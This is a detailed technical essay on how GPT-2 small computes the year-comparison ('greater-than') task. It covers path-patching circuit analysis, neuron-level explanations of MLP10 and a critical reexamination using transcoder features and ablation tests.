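# The GPT-2 greater-than circuit reexamined with transcoders

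## The year-prediction task and the 2023 neuron-level explanation

The greater-than circuit is a group of components inside GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model assigns most of its probability for the next two digits to numbers above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, located the components behind this behaviour and explained one layer of them down to single neurons. Their study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that uses a network's weights and internal activity to work out what the network computes. In 2024 other researchers reexamined that layer using a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active substitute for the layer, and described the layer in different units. Their description should be judged against how much the neuron account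 had already explained.

*IBCircuit* (2026), a paper on finding circuits automatically, still uses the year-prediction task to check a new method against earlier work.

### The parts of the model

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 words, word fragments and groups of digits. It turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and its twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, then add to that vector one after another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the components.

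Each layer has twelve attention heads and one MLP, or feed-forward sublayer. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last token can read from the residual stream at an earlier token and write the result into the stream at the last token. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its 3,072 neurons computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes that sum through a nonlinear function to get an activation, and adds its output vector, multiplied by the activation, to the stream. After layer 11, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

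MLP10 denotes the MLP in layer 10, and a9.h1 denotes attention head 1 in layer 9. A circuit is a small part of the network, a graph of connected heads and MLPs, that suffices for one behaviour. Even without an experiment, we know that some attention head must bring the start year to the end of the prompt, because an MLP there cannot access earlier positions.

### The task

Every prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". Hanna and colleagues replaced "war" with any of 120 nouns that can have a duration (dynasty, siege, pilgrimage, coma). They drew XX, the first two digits of the year, from 11 to 17, and YY, the last two digits of the start year, from 02 to 98.

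The limits on YY come from how GPT-2 tokenizes numbers. Frequent strings get their own token and rarer ones are split, so 1732 becomes "17" and "32" while 1700 is a single token. In ordinary text, the token "17" is never followed by "00", so "00" is an unnatural answer to a prompt ending in "17". The researchers therefore excluded every year that is a single token. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining start years of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer.

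They scored the model in two ways, with p(y) as the probability it gives to the two-digit year y:

- Probability difference: the sum of p(y) over all y > YY, minus the sum of p(y) over all y ≤ YY
- Cutoff sharpness: p(YY+1) − p(YY−1)

Probability difference and cutoff sharpness both run from −1 to 1. Probability difference measures whether the model favours later years, but a model that always answered 99 would do very well on it. Cutoff sharpness guards against that, because it is high only if the model's output changes right at the start year. On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's most likely answer was always valid, and the model reached a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. The cutoff sharpness is low because it compares only two years, while the model spreads its probability over many.

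The model favours later years, but its probabilities fall off some 15 to 20 years after YY. Hanna and colleagues suspect that it has learned how long wars and dynasties tend to last. The name "greater-than" is therefore a slight idealisation of the behaviour.

### Path patching

The researchers used path patching to find the components responsible. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced this method in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues generalized it in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). In path patching, researchers corrupt the information that flows along one route through the network, leave every other route alone, and measure how much the output changes.

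Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, the output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times, once for each path from input to output. To test whether f₁ uses the output of f₀, one replaces only the x in the f₀ term inside f₁ with a different input and measures how much the final output changes.

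For the year task, the different input is a prompt with "01" in place of YY. To test the direct path from MLP10 to the logits, the researchers ran the model on "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and on the same sentence with 1701. They then recomputed the logits for the 1732 prompt using MLP10's direct contribution from the 1701 run, and recorded the change in probability difference. The attention heads and MLP of layer 11 still received MLP10's normal output, so the change reflected only the direct path.

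Using "01" makes the test informative. A component that boosts years after the start year will, when it receives 1701, boost every year from 02 upwards, including 02 to 32, which are wrong for the original prompt. If a component plays no part in the comparison, the swap should have little effect. The method can locate the components involved, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state explicitly that locating a component does not establish what it computes.

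### The circuit and its tests

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output through the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The most important direct paths to the logits came from MLPs 8 to 11 and head a9.h1. They then traced the inputs to those MLPs. MLP11 relies mostly on the three MLPs before it, MLP10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP9 on MLP8 and a9.h1. MLP8 relies on six heads in layers 5 to 8: a5.h1, a5.h5, a6.h9, a7.h10, a8.h8 and a8.h11. The heads in the circuit attend from the end of the prompt to the position of YY.

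To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers gave the normal prompt only to the routes inside it and the "01" prompt to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the original, and the cutoff was slightly sharper than in the intact model. When they reversed the arrangement, with the "01" prompt inside the circuit and the normal prompt outside, the score fell to −36.6%. A circuit that receives "01" still pushes towards years soon after 01, most of which are wrong. The negative score therefore shows that the circuit dominates the answer, but not that the rest of the network has no ability of its own.

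Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three stricter, idealised tests, and the greater-than circuit failed all three. The circuit and the full model did not outperform each other equally often across prompts, as the first test requires. With the circuit knocked out, the remaining network's scores were still statistically related to the original model's. And some of the circuit's connections mattered no more than connections added at random. The first failure is unsurprising, given the circuit's 72.7% against the full model's 81.7%. The other two are more informative, because they mean that some relevant information travels outside the circuit and that the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Still, Shi and colleagues found that circuits of this sort are far from random subnetworks, and none of the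 four they took from trained transformers passed all three tests.

After locating the components involved in the computation, one can examine what each writes to the residual stream. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist proposed multiplying the residual stream midway through the model by the unembedding matrix, and called this the logit lens. Applying the same multiplication to the output of one component is often called direct logit attribution. If the component writes the vector h, its contribution to the logit of token t is the dot product h · u(t), where u(t) is the column of the unembedding matrix for t. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way. Contributions can be separated like this because the final residual stream is a sum that includes each component's output. However, GPT-2 rescales the stream (layer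 normalisation) just before the unembedding, and the dot product ignores this. Hanna and colleagues repeated their measurements with path patching, which includes the rescaling, and got the same patterns at different magnitudes.

The researchers drew the results as heatmaps, with start years on one axis and candidate end years on the other. The attention heads produce a diagonal because they raise the logit of YY, which marks the start year at the end of the prompt. MLPs 9 and 10 produce a triangle because they raise the logits of the years after YY. MLP11 does the same, but only for about the first 50 years after YY. MLP8 matters a lot but produces a diagonal and no triangle, which makes sense once its direct effect on the logits is separated from its effect through the later MLPs. The figures for these two effects are the drops in performance when the researchers patched one kind of route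 and left the other alone.

| Layer | Direct route to the logits | Routes through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP8 mainly acts through the layers above it. MLP10 mostly affects the logits directly, so it is the easiest of the three MLPs to interpret by direct logit attribution.

### Inside MLP10

The researchers patched the direct contribution of each of MLP10's 3,072 neurons, one at a time. For most neurons, the effect on the probability difference was close to zero. They then examined what each of the neurons with the largest effects writes, but this analysis has a limit that applies to any MLP neuron.

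Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, lay out the arithmetic. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons of m·v, where v is the neuron's output vector, the same for every prompt, and m is its activation, which depends on the prompt. So the neuron changes the logit of a candidate year y by

m(YY) × w(y), with w(y) = v · u(y).

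Training fixes the pattern w once and for all. The start year enters only through the multiplier m.

A single neuron cannot compare years by itself, because it can only scale a fixed pattern of effects on the candidate years. If the candidates are 10, 40 and 70 and the war began in year 20 of the century, 40 and 70 are both right and 10 is wrong, so the pattern should step up between 10 and 40 and stay roughly level from 40 to 70. If the war began in year 60, only 70 is right, so the step should be between 40 and 70. Scaling the pattern makes all its steps larger or smaller together, or turns them upside down if the multiplier is negative, but it cannot move them. At best, a single neuron can favour later years whatever the start year, which is more or less what the fourth most important neuron in MLP10 does.

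A sum of neurons doesn't have this limit, because each neuron has its own pattern and its own multiplier. For example, ten neurons could each cover one decade. Each would raise only the years in its decade, and fire only when the start year comes before that decade. Their sum would follow the start year fairly closely, in steps of a decade, even though each neuron's pattern stays fixed.

The real neurons are much less tidy. The third most important contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and shows a distinct pattern for all the others. The tenth lowers the logit of every candidate year, but only when the start year falls in roughly the last decade of the century. Lowering all years equally leaves their order unchanged, so this neuron doesn't compare years. It presumably ranks tenth because it affects the score by moving probability away from year tokens altogether when few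 of them would be right.

When Hanna and colleagues summed the contributions of the top ten neurons, the result was a rough greater-than. Summing the top 100 or 200 gave a clearer one, with the total rising consistently between YY and YY+1. The claim that few neurons matter therefore holds only for the coarse shape, since the clean edge at the start year takes many small contributions from up to 200 neurons, about 6.5% of the layer. The evidence for the sums is mostly visual and depends on how triangular a heatmap looks.

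The analysis has a larger gap on the input side. It gives the pattern each neuron writes and how strongly the neuron fires for each start year, but it does not explain why a neuron fires for start years in the sixties, say, and not in the thirties. Explaining that would require connecting the neuron's input weights to how the residual stream represents the start year.

### What stayed open

To see how the model represents the start year, Hanna and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the residual stream entering the MLPs. The vectors lay along a curve in order of start year. The outputs of the relevant heads had the same ordering, and so did most of the model's token embeddings, except for a separate cluster for 02 to 09. Removing these directions hardly changed performance, which is evidence against the idea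 that the MLPs compare years by reading off a position on the curve. When the researchers erased all linearly readable information about YY from the heads' output, the probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%. They call this only slightly lower, though a drop of 17 points seems substantial. Most of the ability survived, and they concluded that the ordering may not fully explain it.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, quote this admission and report more success with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer and much larger model. They asked it for the maximum of two numbers and could change its answer by altering its activations along single directions that encode the size of each number. Neurons in one MLP then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next MLP combine these local results into an overall result. The resemblance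 to GPT-2's pooled partial patterns is suggestive, but the finding is hard to apply to GPT-2 because the task is different and because Bhardia and colleagues, who compared number-comparison circuits across model families, found a consistent structure among Qwen models and qualitatively different ones in other families.

Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit is also active on prompts about the price range of luxury goods and, with one more MLP and two more heads, on rising sequences of years. The same circuit also produces errors. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the correct year is earlier than 17YY, but the model uses the circuit and predicts a later one. It makes the same mistake with dates BC, which count down. On "17YY is smaller than 17", which the circuit could have solved, the model does not use the circuit and repeats YY.

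These results bear on whether GPT-2 small does arithmetic on this task or looks answers up. If it looks them up, the attention heads deliver YY and the MLPs boost the years that training has associated with YY as later. The misfires would then be cases where the model uses the right table in the wrong context. The model fails at "less than" and "equal to", and there is only weak evidence that it uses the ordering of years, so a general grasp of number seems unlikely. However, it reuses one mechanism for wars, prices and plain sequences, which is evidence against rote recall of particular sentences. Accuracy on the task cannot settle the question, because a complete lookup table and a comparison rule would give identical answers across the hundred two-digit tokens.

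Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and generalisation. They call it "complex but general" in the abstract in the conference proceedings, while a later version of the paper omits the words "but general".

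## What the transcoder features in layer 10 read and write

The neuron-level analysis of MLP10 did not explain why a neuron fires for some start years and not for others. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) reexamines the same layer with a method that traces a unit's activation back to the input tokens but requires units other than neurons.

### Why neurons are awkward units

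Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated concepts. MLP10 contributes to predictions on every kind of text, so a neuron that helps predict years may also fire on text unrelated to dates. Its input weights then have to serve all of these uses, which makes them hard to interpret.

Before 2024, the usual remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector of activations as the sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. These vectors tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. However, a sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point and leaves out how an MLP turns one state into the next. Each of its vectors is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. To explain how a vector before the MLP affects a vector after it, one might have to follow thousands of neurons together.

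Researchers had worked around this by intervening on the model or by approximating the MLP with its gradient. Dunefsky and colleagues object that the connections found this way hold only for the prompt used to find them. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general result but hides which connections matter on a particular prompt.

### The transcoder

A transcoder is a substitute for the whole MLP. It receives the same input vector x and tries to produce the same output, but it does so with many more hidden units, of which only a small share are active at a time. Its two steps are

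z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Each hidden unit in the transcoder is a feature with two vectors. The encoder vector e (a row of W_enc) determines when the feature fires, and the decoder vector d (a column of W_dec) determines what it writes. To compute feature i's activation, the transcoder takes the dot product of eᵢ with the input, adds a constant and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It then multiplies dᵢ by the activation and adds the result to the output.

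The training procedure adjusts the weights to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ₁‖z(x)‖₁

The left term is the squared error between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. The right term is an L1 penalty, which here is the sum of all the activations multiplied by a constant λ₁. Every active feature adds to this penalty, so training favours solutions with few active features. A larger λ₁ gives a sparser transcoder that approximates the MLP less accurately. A transcoder can stand in for the MLP's computation because it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. A sparse autoencoder has the same architecture and penalty but is trained to reconstruct its own input.

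Each GPT-2 small transcoder is 32 times as wide as the residual stream, so it has 32 × 768 = 24,576 features, eight times the number of neurons in the MLP. According to an appendix of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the researchers trained the transcoders on 60 million tokens. The filenames in pchlenski's *gpt2-transcoders* release give the same width and indicate that the transcoders take the residual stream after layer normalisation as input, as the real MLP does.

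The training loss rewards only sparsity and accuracy, so it doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the features. The researchers tested interpretability on Pythia-410M, a larger open model. They shuffled 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, then looked at the text that activated each one most strongly, without knowing which kind each feature was. They judged 41 of the transcoder features interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 not, compared with 38, 8 and 4 for the autoencoder. The two kinds of features seem about equally interpretable, although the researchers were the judges, and a feature's strongest examples can look more coherent than the rest of its activity.

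### Tracing what makes a feature fire

Let feature j belong to a late layer and feature i to an earlier one. Before its ReLU, feature j computes eⱼ · x plus a constant. The input x is a residual stream, so it is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. If a transcoder replaces the earlier MLP, that MLP's share of the sum is itself a sum, with one term zᵢdᵢ for each feature. Multiplying out the dot product gives the contribution of feature i to feature j:

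zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor, feature i's activation, depends on the prompt. The second, which Dunefsky and colleagues call input-invariant, is a fixed number that one can compute from the weights without running the model. If the second factor is 0.5, each unit of activation in feature i adds 0.5 to feature j's input, whatever the text.

A connection with a large fixed factor may matter little in practice, because feature i may hardly ever fire. The researchers compared the ranking by weights alone with the ranking by average contribution on real text. The two rankings shared six of the top ten layer-0 inputs to one layer-5 feature, but only three of the top ten layer-2 inputs to a layer-8 feature. The weights therefore show which connections are possible, but are a much rougher guide to which ones the model uses.

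The year task needs one more step, because the start year and the prediction are at different tokens. An attention head does two separable things. It assigns a score to each earlier token, and it multiplies the residual stream at each of those tokens by a fixed value-output matrix, W_OV, before adding the results together in proportion to the scores. Suppose the head gives the YY token a score of a. The contribution of a layer-0 feature i at that token to feature j at the end of the prompt is then

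a × zᵢ × (dᵢ · W_OVᵀeⱼ)

The vector W_OVᵀeⱼ acts as an encoder vector at the earlier token and identifies what feature j will respond to after the head moves it. The bracket again contains only weights.

This formula treats the score a as given, so it can describe what a head carries from the YY token but not why the head attends there. The method also treats layer normalisation as multiplication by a constant, although the factor depends on the input. Treating the score as given leaves out something that measurably affects performance on the year task. Hanna and colleagues found that attention to YY changes with the start year and is rather low for 01. When they corrupted the information that determines where the circuit's heads attend, performance fell by 15% relative to the circuit. Corrupting what the heads carry from the YY position disrupted the circuit entirely, so the method keeps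 the more important part.

### De-embedding

The same dot product can show which tokens activate a feature. Each token enters the model as a vector called its embedding. The dot product of this embedding with a feature's encoder vector is the token's de-embedding score, which measures how strongly the token would directly activate the feature. Sorting all 50,257 tokens by this score puts the inputs that the feature detects at the top. For one layer-0 feature, the top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish.

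Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify features from such information alone, without seeing the text that activated them. In one case, they traced the inputs to a layer-8 feature on a prompt where it fired strongly. The layer-0 features behind it had de-embeddings for semicolons at the current token, for years such as 1973 one token earlier, and for an opening bracket several tokens before that. An intermediate layer-6 feature pointed to surnames. They guessed that the layer-8 feature fires on semicolons inside academic citations, and its strongest examples matched that guess. Their guess was wrong for another layer-8 feature, which fires on economic statistics.

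Scores of this kind are most trustworthy in layer 0, where almost nothing lies between the embedding and the MLP. In layer 10, a direct score would leave out ten layers of processing and would not account for YY being at another token. For MLP10, the researchers therefore followed the weights from an MLP10 feature back through a9.h1 to the layer-0 features, and then de-embedded those.

### From one prompt to a hundred

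The case study began with a single prompt. To find the most important paths, the researchers computed the contribution of every earlier component, kept the largest contributors, and repeated the process for each of those. Features of MLP10 received high attributions, and earlier features activated them through attention head a9.h1.

The researchers next ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", because one prompt can't show how a feature's activation depends on the start year. (The set includes 1700, which the 2023 study excluded.) They ranked the MLP10 features by the variance of their activation across these prompts. Since the prompts differ only in YY, a high variance means the feature is sensitive to the start year. The ranking would miss a feature that fired equally strongly on every prompt and always favoured later years, because its variance would be zero, even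 though it would help with most answers. The fourth most important neuron in the 2023 study behaves much like this.

Dunefsky and colleagues then used the weights alone to look for the layer-0 features most strongly connected to the high-variance MLP10 features through a9.h1. The top five de-embedding tokens for these layer-0 features almost always included two-digit numbers. Only 100 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so five tokens drawn at random would include one about 1% of the time. The researchers call the result somewhat unexpected.

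Ranking by variance selects features that respond to the start year on these prompts, so number tokens should have some influence on them. A feature selected this way could still respond more strongly to something unrelated in other contexts. That numbers outrank nearly everything else in the vocabulary, based on the weights alone, is therefore evidence that these features specialise in numbers, at least in their input through a9.h1. Random tokens are a lenient baseline, though. If a9.h1 mostly carries numbers, it might connect almost any MLP10 feature to number tokens, and a comparison with low-variance features would help to rule this out.

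### The three main features

For each of the three features with the highest variance (1954, 21238 and 10437), the researchers plotted two curves over the hundred two-digit numbers, showing the feature's direct logit attribution for each number as a candidate end year and its de-embedding score for each number as a start year.

The researchers built the second curve for each MLP10 feature from the ten layer-0 features most strongly connected to it. They computed how strongly each two-digit number activates each of the ten, took a weighted sum, and then rescaled and recentred the sum to fit on the same axes as the logit curve.

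As a result, the de-embedding curves have no absolute scale. A peak over a range of years means that those years drive the feature more than other years do. The height of the peak can't be compared between features, and the zero line has no meaning. The curve also doesn't show which start years turn the feature on, since that depends on a threshold that the curve leaves out.

Each feature has its highest de-embedding scores for start years in a certain range, meaning it responds most to those years. It raises the logits of years after that range and lowers the logits of years before it. These effects are moderate, less than one logit in either direction. A gap of one logit between two candidates makes one of them about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

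The three features are easier to interpret than the neurons were, because what each one writes fits what it responds to. Each responds when the war's start year is in a certain range, and favours the years that come after.

### Why the comparison still lies in the sum

Like a single neuron, a single feature can't compute greater-than, because it only scales a fixed pattern. A feature is more limited than a neuron in one way, because ReLU never gives a negative activation and so the prompt can't flip the sign of the feature's pattern.

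An invented example shows how the sum gets around this. Feature P writes −1 to every year up to 20 and +1 to every later year. Feature Q does the same with the step at 60. For a war that begins in year 40 of the century, both features fire with activation 1. A third feature, R, has its step at 40 and then also fires with activation 1.

| Candidate end year | P | Q | P + Q | R | P + Q + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
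| 00 to 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| 21 to 40 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 41 to 60 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 61 to 99 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +3 |

With P and Q alone, the sum correctly favours years after 60 and disfavours years up to 20. It is flat between the two steps, so the incorrect year 25 gets the same score as the correct year 55. R splits the flat stretch in the correct place. If the war began in year 30 instead, and P and R fired, the sum would be flat from 21 to 40, and the boundary would again be blurred, though over 20 years instead of 40.

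The blur would hardly affect the probability difference, the main measure of performance. If P and Q were the only influences on the hundred candidates, the probability difference for a start year of 40 would be 86% after the softmax, because the 39 years after 60 would receive most of the probability. The cutoff sharpness would be zero, since years 39 and 41 would be equally likely. A few broad features can therefore produce a high probability difference without locating the start year to within a decade.

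Changing the activations of P and Q can't move their steps, but if their patterns sloped instead, it could move the point where their sum crosses zero. Suppose both patterns rise at the same constant rate between years 20 and 60, with P crossing zero at 20 and Q at 60. With equal activations, their sum crosses zero at 40. If P fires three times as strongly as Q, the crossing moves to 30. Two overlapping features could then follow the start year across a range of years, but the transition would be gradual instead of sharp. GPT-2 small does have a sharp edge at the start year, so either many more features or other parts of the model must supply it.

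### The route through a9.h1

Dunefsky and colleagues write that their path analysis corroborates the 2023 study, and it clearly does on two points. Both studies find that MLP10 plays a major role and that a9.h1 brings information about the start year to the end of the prompt. The agreement is informative because the methods differ. The 2023 study corrupted parts of the original model, while the transcoder study multiplied out the weights and activations of a substitute.

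The earlier results give less support to the direct step from a9.h1 to MLP10. In the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found, MLP10 relies mostly on MLPs 8 and 9, and a9.h1 feeds mainly into MLP9, which would mean that much of the start-year information MLP10 receives has already passed through other MLPs. In the transcoder analysis, the MLP10 features receive it directly from a9.h1.

The path patching and transcoder results can both be true. Path patching corrupts everything MLP9 sends to MLP10 at once and measures the damage to the final score. The transcoder method splits MLP9's output among thousands of features but counts what a head brings from one token as a single contribution, and it keeps only the largest contributions. If MLP9's influence is spread over many small terms, a9.h1 can rank first even though MLP9 contributes more in total. Comparing the summed contributions of all MLP8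 and MLP9 features with that of a9.h1 would show whether this is the explanation.

For now, the de-embedding curves are best read as describing one route into MLP10. They leave out whatever arrives through MLPs 8 and 9, including what MLP8 gets from six other heads. They also simplify the start of the route by using only MLP0. Hanna and colleagues found that most of what the circuit's heads carry from the YY position comes from MLPs 0 to 3 and three layer-0 heads.

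The new result is a partial explanation, based on weights, of why a unit in MLP10 fires for certain start years. For the high-variance features, the explanation traces a path from number tokens through layer-0 features and a9.h1 to the encoder vector. The same formula could be applied to an MLP10 neuron by replacing eⱼ with the neuron's input weight vector. The transcoders add readable layer-0 features at the start of the path and layer-10 units whose inputs and outputs make sense together.

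## How well a few features reproduce the comparison

The three main features are easy to interpret, but their curves don't show how much of MLP10's computation such features account for. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by keeping only a few features and measuring how well GPT-2 small still completed the prompts. They ran the same test on neurons to see whether features or neurons give a shorter description of the computation.

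### The ablation test

The test uses the same 100 prompts and the same ranking of features by variance. The researchers ranked MLP10's neurons in the same way. They then kept the top k features or neurons and set the activations of the rest to zero (zero ablation). For the feature runs, the transcoder replaced MLP10. For each k, they recorded the mean probability difference and compared it with the scores of the intact model, the model with the full transcoder, and the model without MLP10.

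A feature and a neuron have about the same number of parameters (768 input weights, 768 output weights and a bias), so comparing them at the same k is reasonable. The first version of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives the range of k as 1 to 65. The later version gives it as 1 to 100, but the last label on the plot's horizontal axis is 60.

The features outperform the neurons when fewer than 24 of either are used. The score drops sharply around the 24th feature. The researchers traced the drop to that feature, tc10[5315], and also plotted the curve without it. They conclude that a handful of features recovers most of the original model's performance and that matching this takes many more neurons. Even the full transcoder does not recover all of the original performance.

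Keeping all 3,072 neurons recovers MLP10 and its original score. Keeping all 24,576 features gives the full transcoder, which scores lower. The neuron curve must therefore overtake the feature curve as k grows, so the features do better only when k is small.

### How much there was to recover

"Most of the original performance" is hard to interpret without knowing the score of a model that has no MLP10. The researchers plotted that score but did not state it in the text. The plot's vertical axis is labeled from 0.65 to 0.85 in steps of 0.05, and no line runs off the plot, so the model without MLP10 scores above 0.60 and the intact model below 0.90. The model therefore keeps at least two thirds of its original score without the layer.

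A better measure would be the share of MLP10's contribution to the score that the features recover. Suppose, with invented figures, that the intact model scores 0.84, the model without MLP10 scores 0.68, and the model with a handful of features in its place scores 0.80. The features would then recover 95% of the original score but only 75% of what MLP10 adds to it.

The small gap seems odd given the 2023 result, in which corrupting MLP10's direct path to the logits removed 56% of the performance. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of intervention. The "01" prompt used in 2023 made MLP10 promote wrong years, whereas zeroing only removes its output, and MLPs 9 and 11 still promote later years without it. GPT-2 small may also be unusually robust to such losses. The researchers noticed that replacing an MLP's output with its average did little damage on ordinary text. They suspect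 that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, led the model to develop backups.

### The harmful feature

The feature at which performance drops, tc10[5315], has a flatter direct effect on the logits than the three main features and boosts all the year tokens about equally. Dunefsky and colleagues write that this might explain why it contributes to poor performance.

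The way they computed the score makes that explanation unlikely. According to an appendix, they applied the softmax to the hundred two-digit tokens alone. If ℓ(y) is the logit of year y, its probability is

p(y) = exp(ℓ(y)) / Σ exp(ℓ(j)),

where the sum runs over all hundred years j. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(c), which cancels. A feature that raised every year by exactly the same amount would leave the score unchanged. Even with a softmax over the whole vocabulary, it would shift probability from other tokens to years, which makes a positive probability difference larger. The paper does not draw this inference, but it follows directly from the definition of the metric.

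The harm must come from something else the feature does, possibly the unevenness of its boost across years. The axis of its plot is labelled from 0.75 to 1.10, so the boost varies by at most about 0.4 logits between years, whereas the plots of the three main features span a logit or more. But each feature has one curve rather than one per prompt, so the curve presumably shows the effect of a single unit of activation. If the feature fired at strength 5, a difference of 0.4 logits would become 2, which would multiply the probability of one year relative to another by about seven. That would do harm if the favoured years tended to come before the start year.

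The final layer normalisation is another possible cause. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so a feature that makes the stream larger shrinks the gaps between all the logits. If the divisor grows by 10%, a gap of 2 logits falls to 1.82, and the odds between two years fall from 7.4 to 6.2. The years stay in the same order, but the probability difference falls. The feature could also disturb layer 11, whose attention heads and MLP receive MLP10's output. To test whether the uneven output is enough to cause the drop, one could hold layer 11 and the divisor at their values without the feature, then add only the feature's direct contribution.

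Deleting tc10[5315] would raise the score whether or not the real MLP10 writes anything like that feature. If MLP10 does write something similar, the deletion makes the substitute better at the task but less like the layer. Otherwise, the deletion corrects a transcoder error.

### Whether the neurons had a fair test

Hanna and colleagues ranked neurons by how much the model's score changed when they patched each one. A ranking by variance accounts for how much a unit's activation varies, but not for what the unit writes. For example, a neuron with an activation variance of 4 and an output vector of length 0.1 ranks above one with a variance of 1 and an output vector of length 1, although the variance of what it writes is only 0.04, against 1 for the other. This may affect transcoders less, because training procedures for such networks often keep all decoder vectors the same length. The 2024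 neuron curve therefore shows what k high-variance neurons can do, and k well-chosen neurons might do better. Choosing the k features well might also improve their results, since the variance ranking also included tc10[5315].

Zero ablation probably favours the features too. A feature is zero on most inputs, but GPT-2's neurons seldom are, because their activation function is smoother than ReLU and gives slightly negative outputs for many inputs. Small average outputs from thousands of neurons can add up to a sizeable constant that layer 11 was trained to work with, and zeroing the neurons removes it. The transcoder has a learned constant, b_dec, which can absorb much of the layer's average output and presumably stays in place when the features are zeroed. The feature curve may therefore start from a better value before any features are included. Setting each discarded unit to its average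 over the prompts, instead of zero, would remove most of this advantage.

The researchers removed tc10[5315] after seeing the damage it did, and the paper describes no similar search for harmful neurons. They also used the same prompts to rank the units, find the harmful feature and measure the benefit of removing it. A feature that hurts on these 100 sentences might help on others. The sentences all share the same wording, noun and century, while the 2023 study used 120 nouns and seven centuries. However, with fewer than 24 units, the features do better than the neurons even without the removal, and this is the more important part of the result.

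It is plausible that transcoder features do better than neurons here, because transcoders are trained to use few active units at a time and GPT-2's neurons are not. The size of the lead is much less certain. Repeating the test on new prompts, with neurons ranked by their causal effect and ablated units set to their average activation instead of zero, would take little computation and would settle most of these doubts.

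### Why the 2023 and 2024 scores differ in meaning

Hanna and colleagues also reported a probability difference, 81.7% for the intact model. That number can't be placed on the 2024 plot because the two studies use the term for different quantities.

The prompts from 2024 include the start year 1799, and no two-digit year is later than 99. Every answer therefore counts as wrong, and the prompt always scores −1. A perfect model would score 1 on the other 99 prompts, so its mean would be (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98. Hanna and colleagues avoided this by using only start years from 02 to 98.

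They had also excluded years that GPT-2 reads as a single token, such as 1700. The 2024 paper does not explain how it handled 1700. If 1700 remained one token, the prompt contained no separate YY token for a9.h1 to read. Either way, 1700 has little effect on the mean, because one prompt in a hundred can change the mean by at most 0.02 and any answer except 00 would be correct.

Restricting the softmax to year tokens probably matters more. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to two-digit years, and 95% of that share goes to years after YY. Over the whole vocabulary, the probability difference is 0.90 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.81. Over the year tokens alone, it is 0.90, which is nine points higher for identical behaviour. This doesn't affect comparisons between curves within the 2024 plot, because every curve uses the same metric.

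### From the layer to the verbal account

Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that MLP10 may work roughly as a small set of features, each of which responds to one range of start years and raises the logits of the years after it. This explains MLP10 only if the transcoder matches the layer, a few features match the transcoder, and the description matches those features. The ablation test gives evidence about the first two conditions, but only through the task score.

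A task score is a weak test of whether the transcoder matches MLP10, because two layers could write quite different vectors and still give later years the same total probability. Comparing the vectors on the year prompts would be more direct. The closest measurement on general text covers the whole model. When the researchers replaced all twelve MLPs with transcoders, the model's cross-entropy loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose from 3.59 to 4.23 nats. The typical probability given to the correct token was thus about 1.9 times lower. With the original MLPs kept in layers 0 and 11, where the transcoders had the largest errors, the loss was 4.06. These figures combine the errors of ten or twelve transcoders, so they can't be used to judge the one for layer 10.

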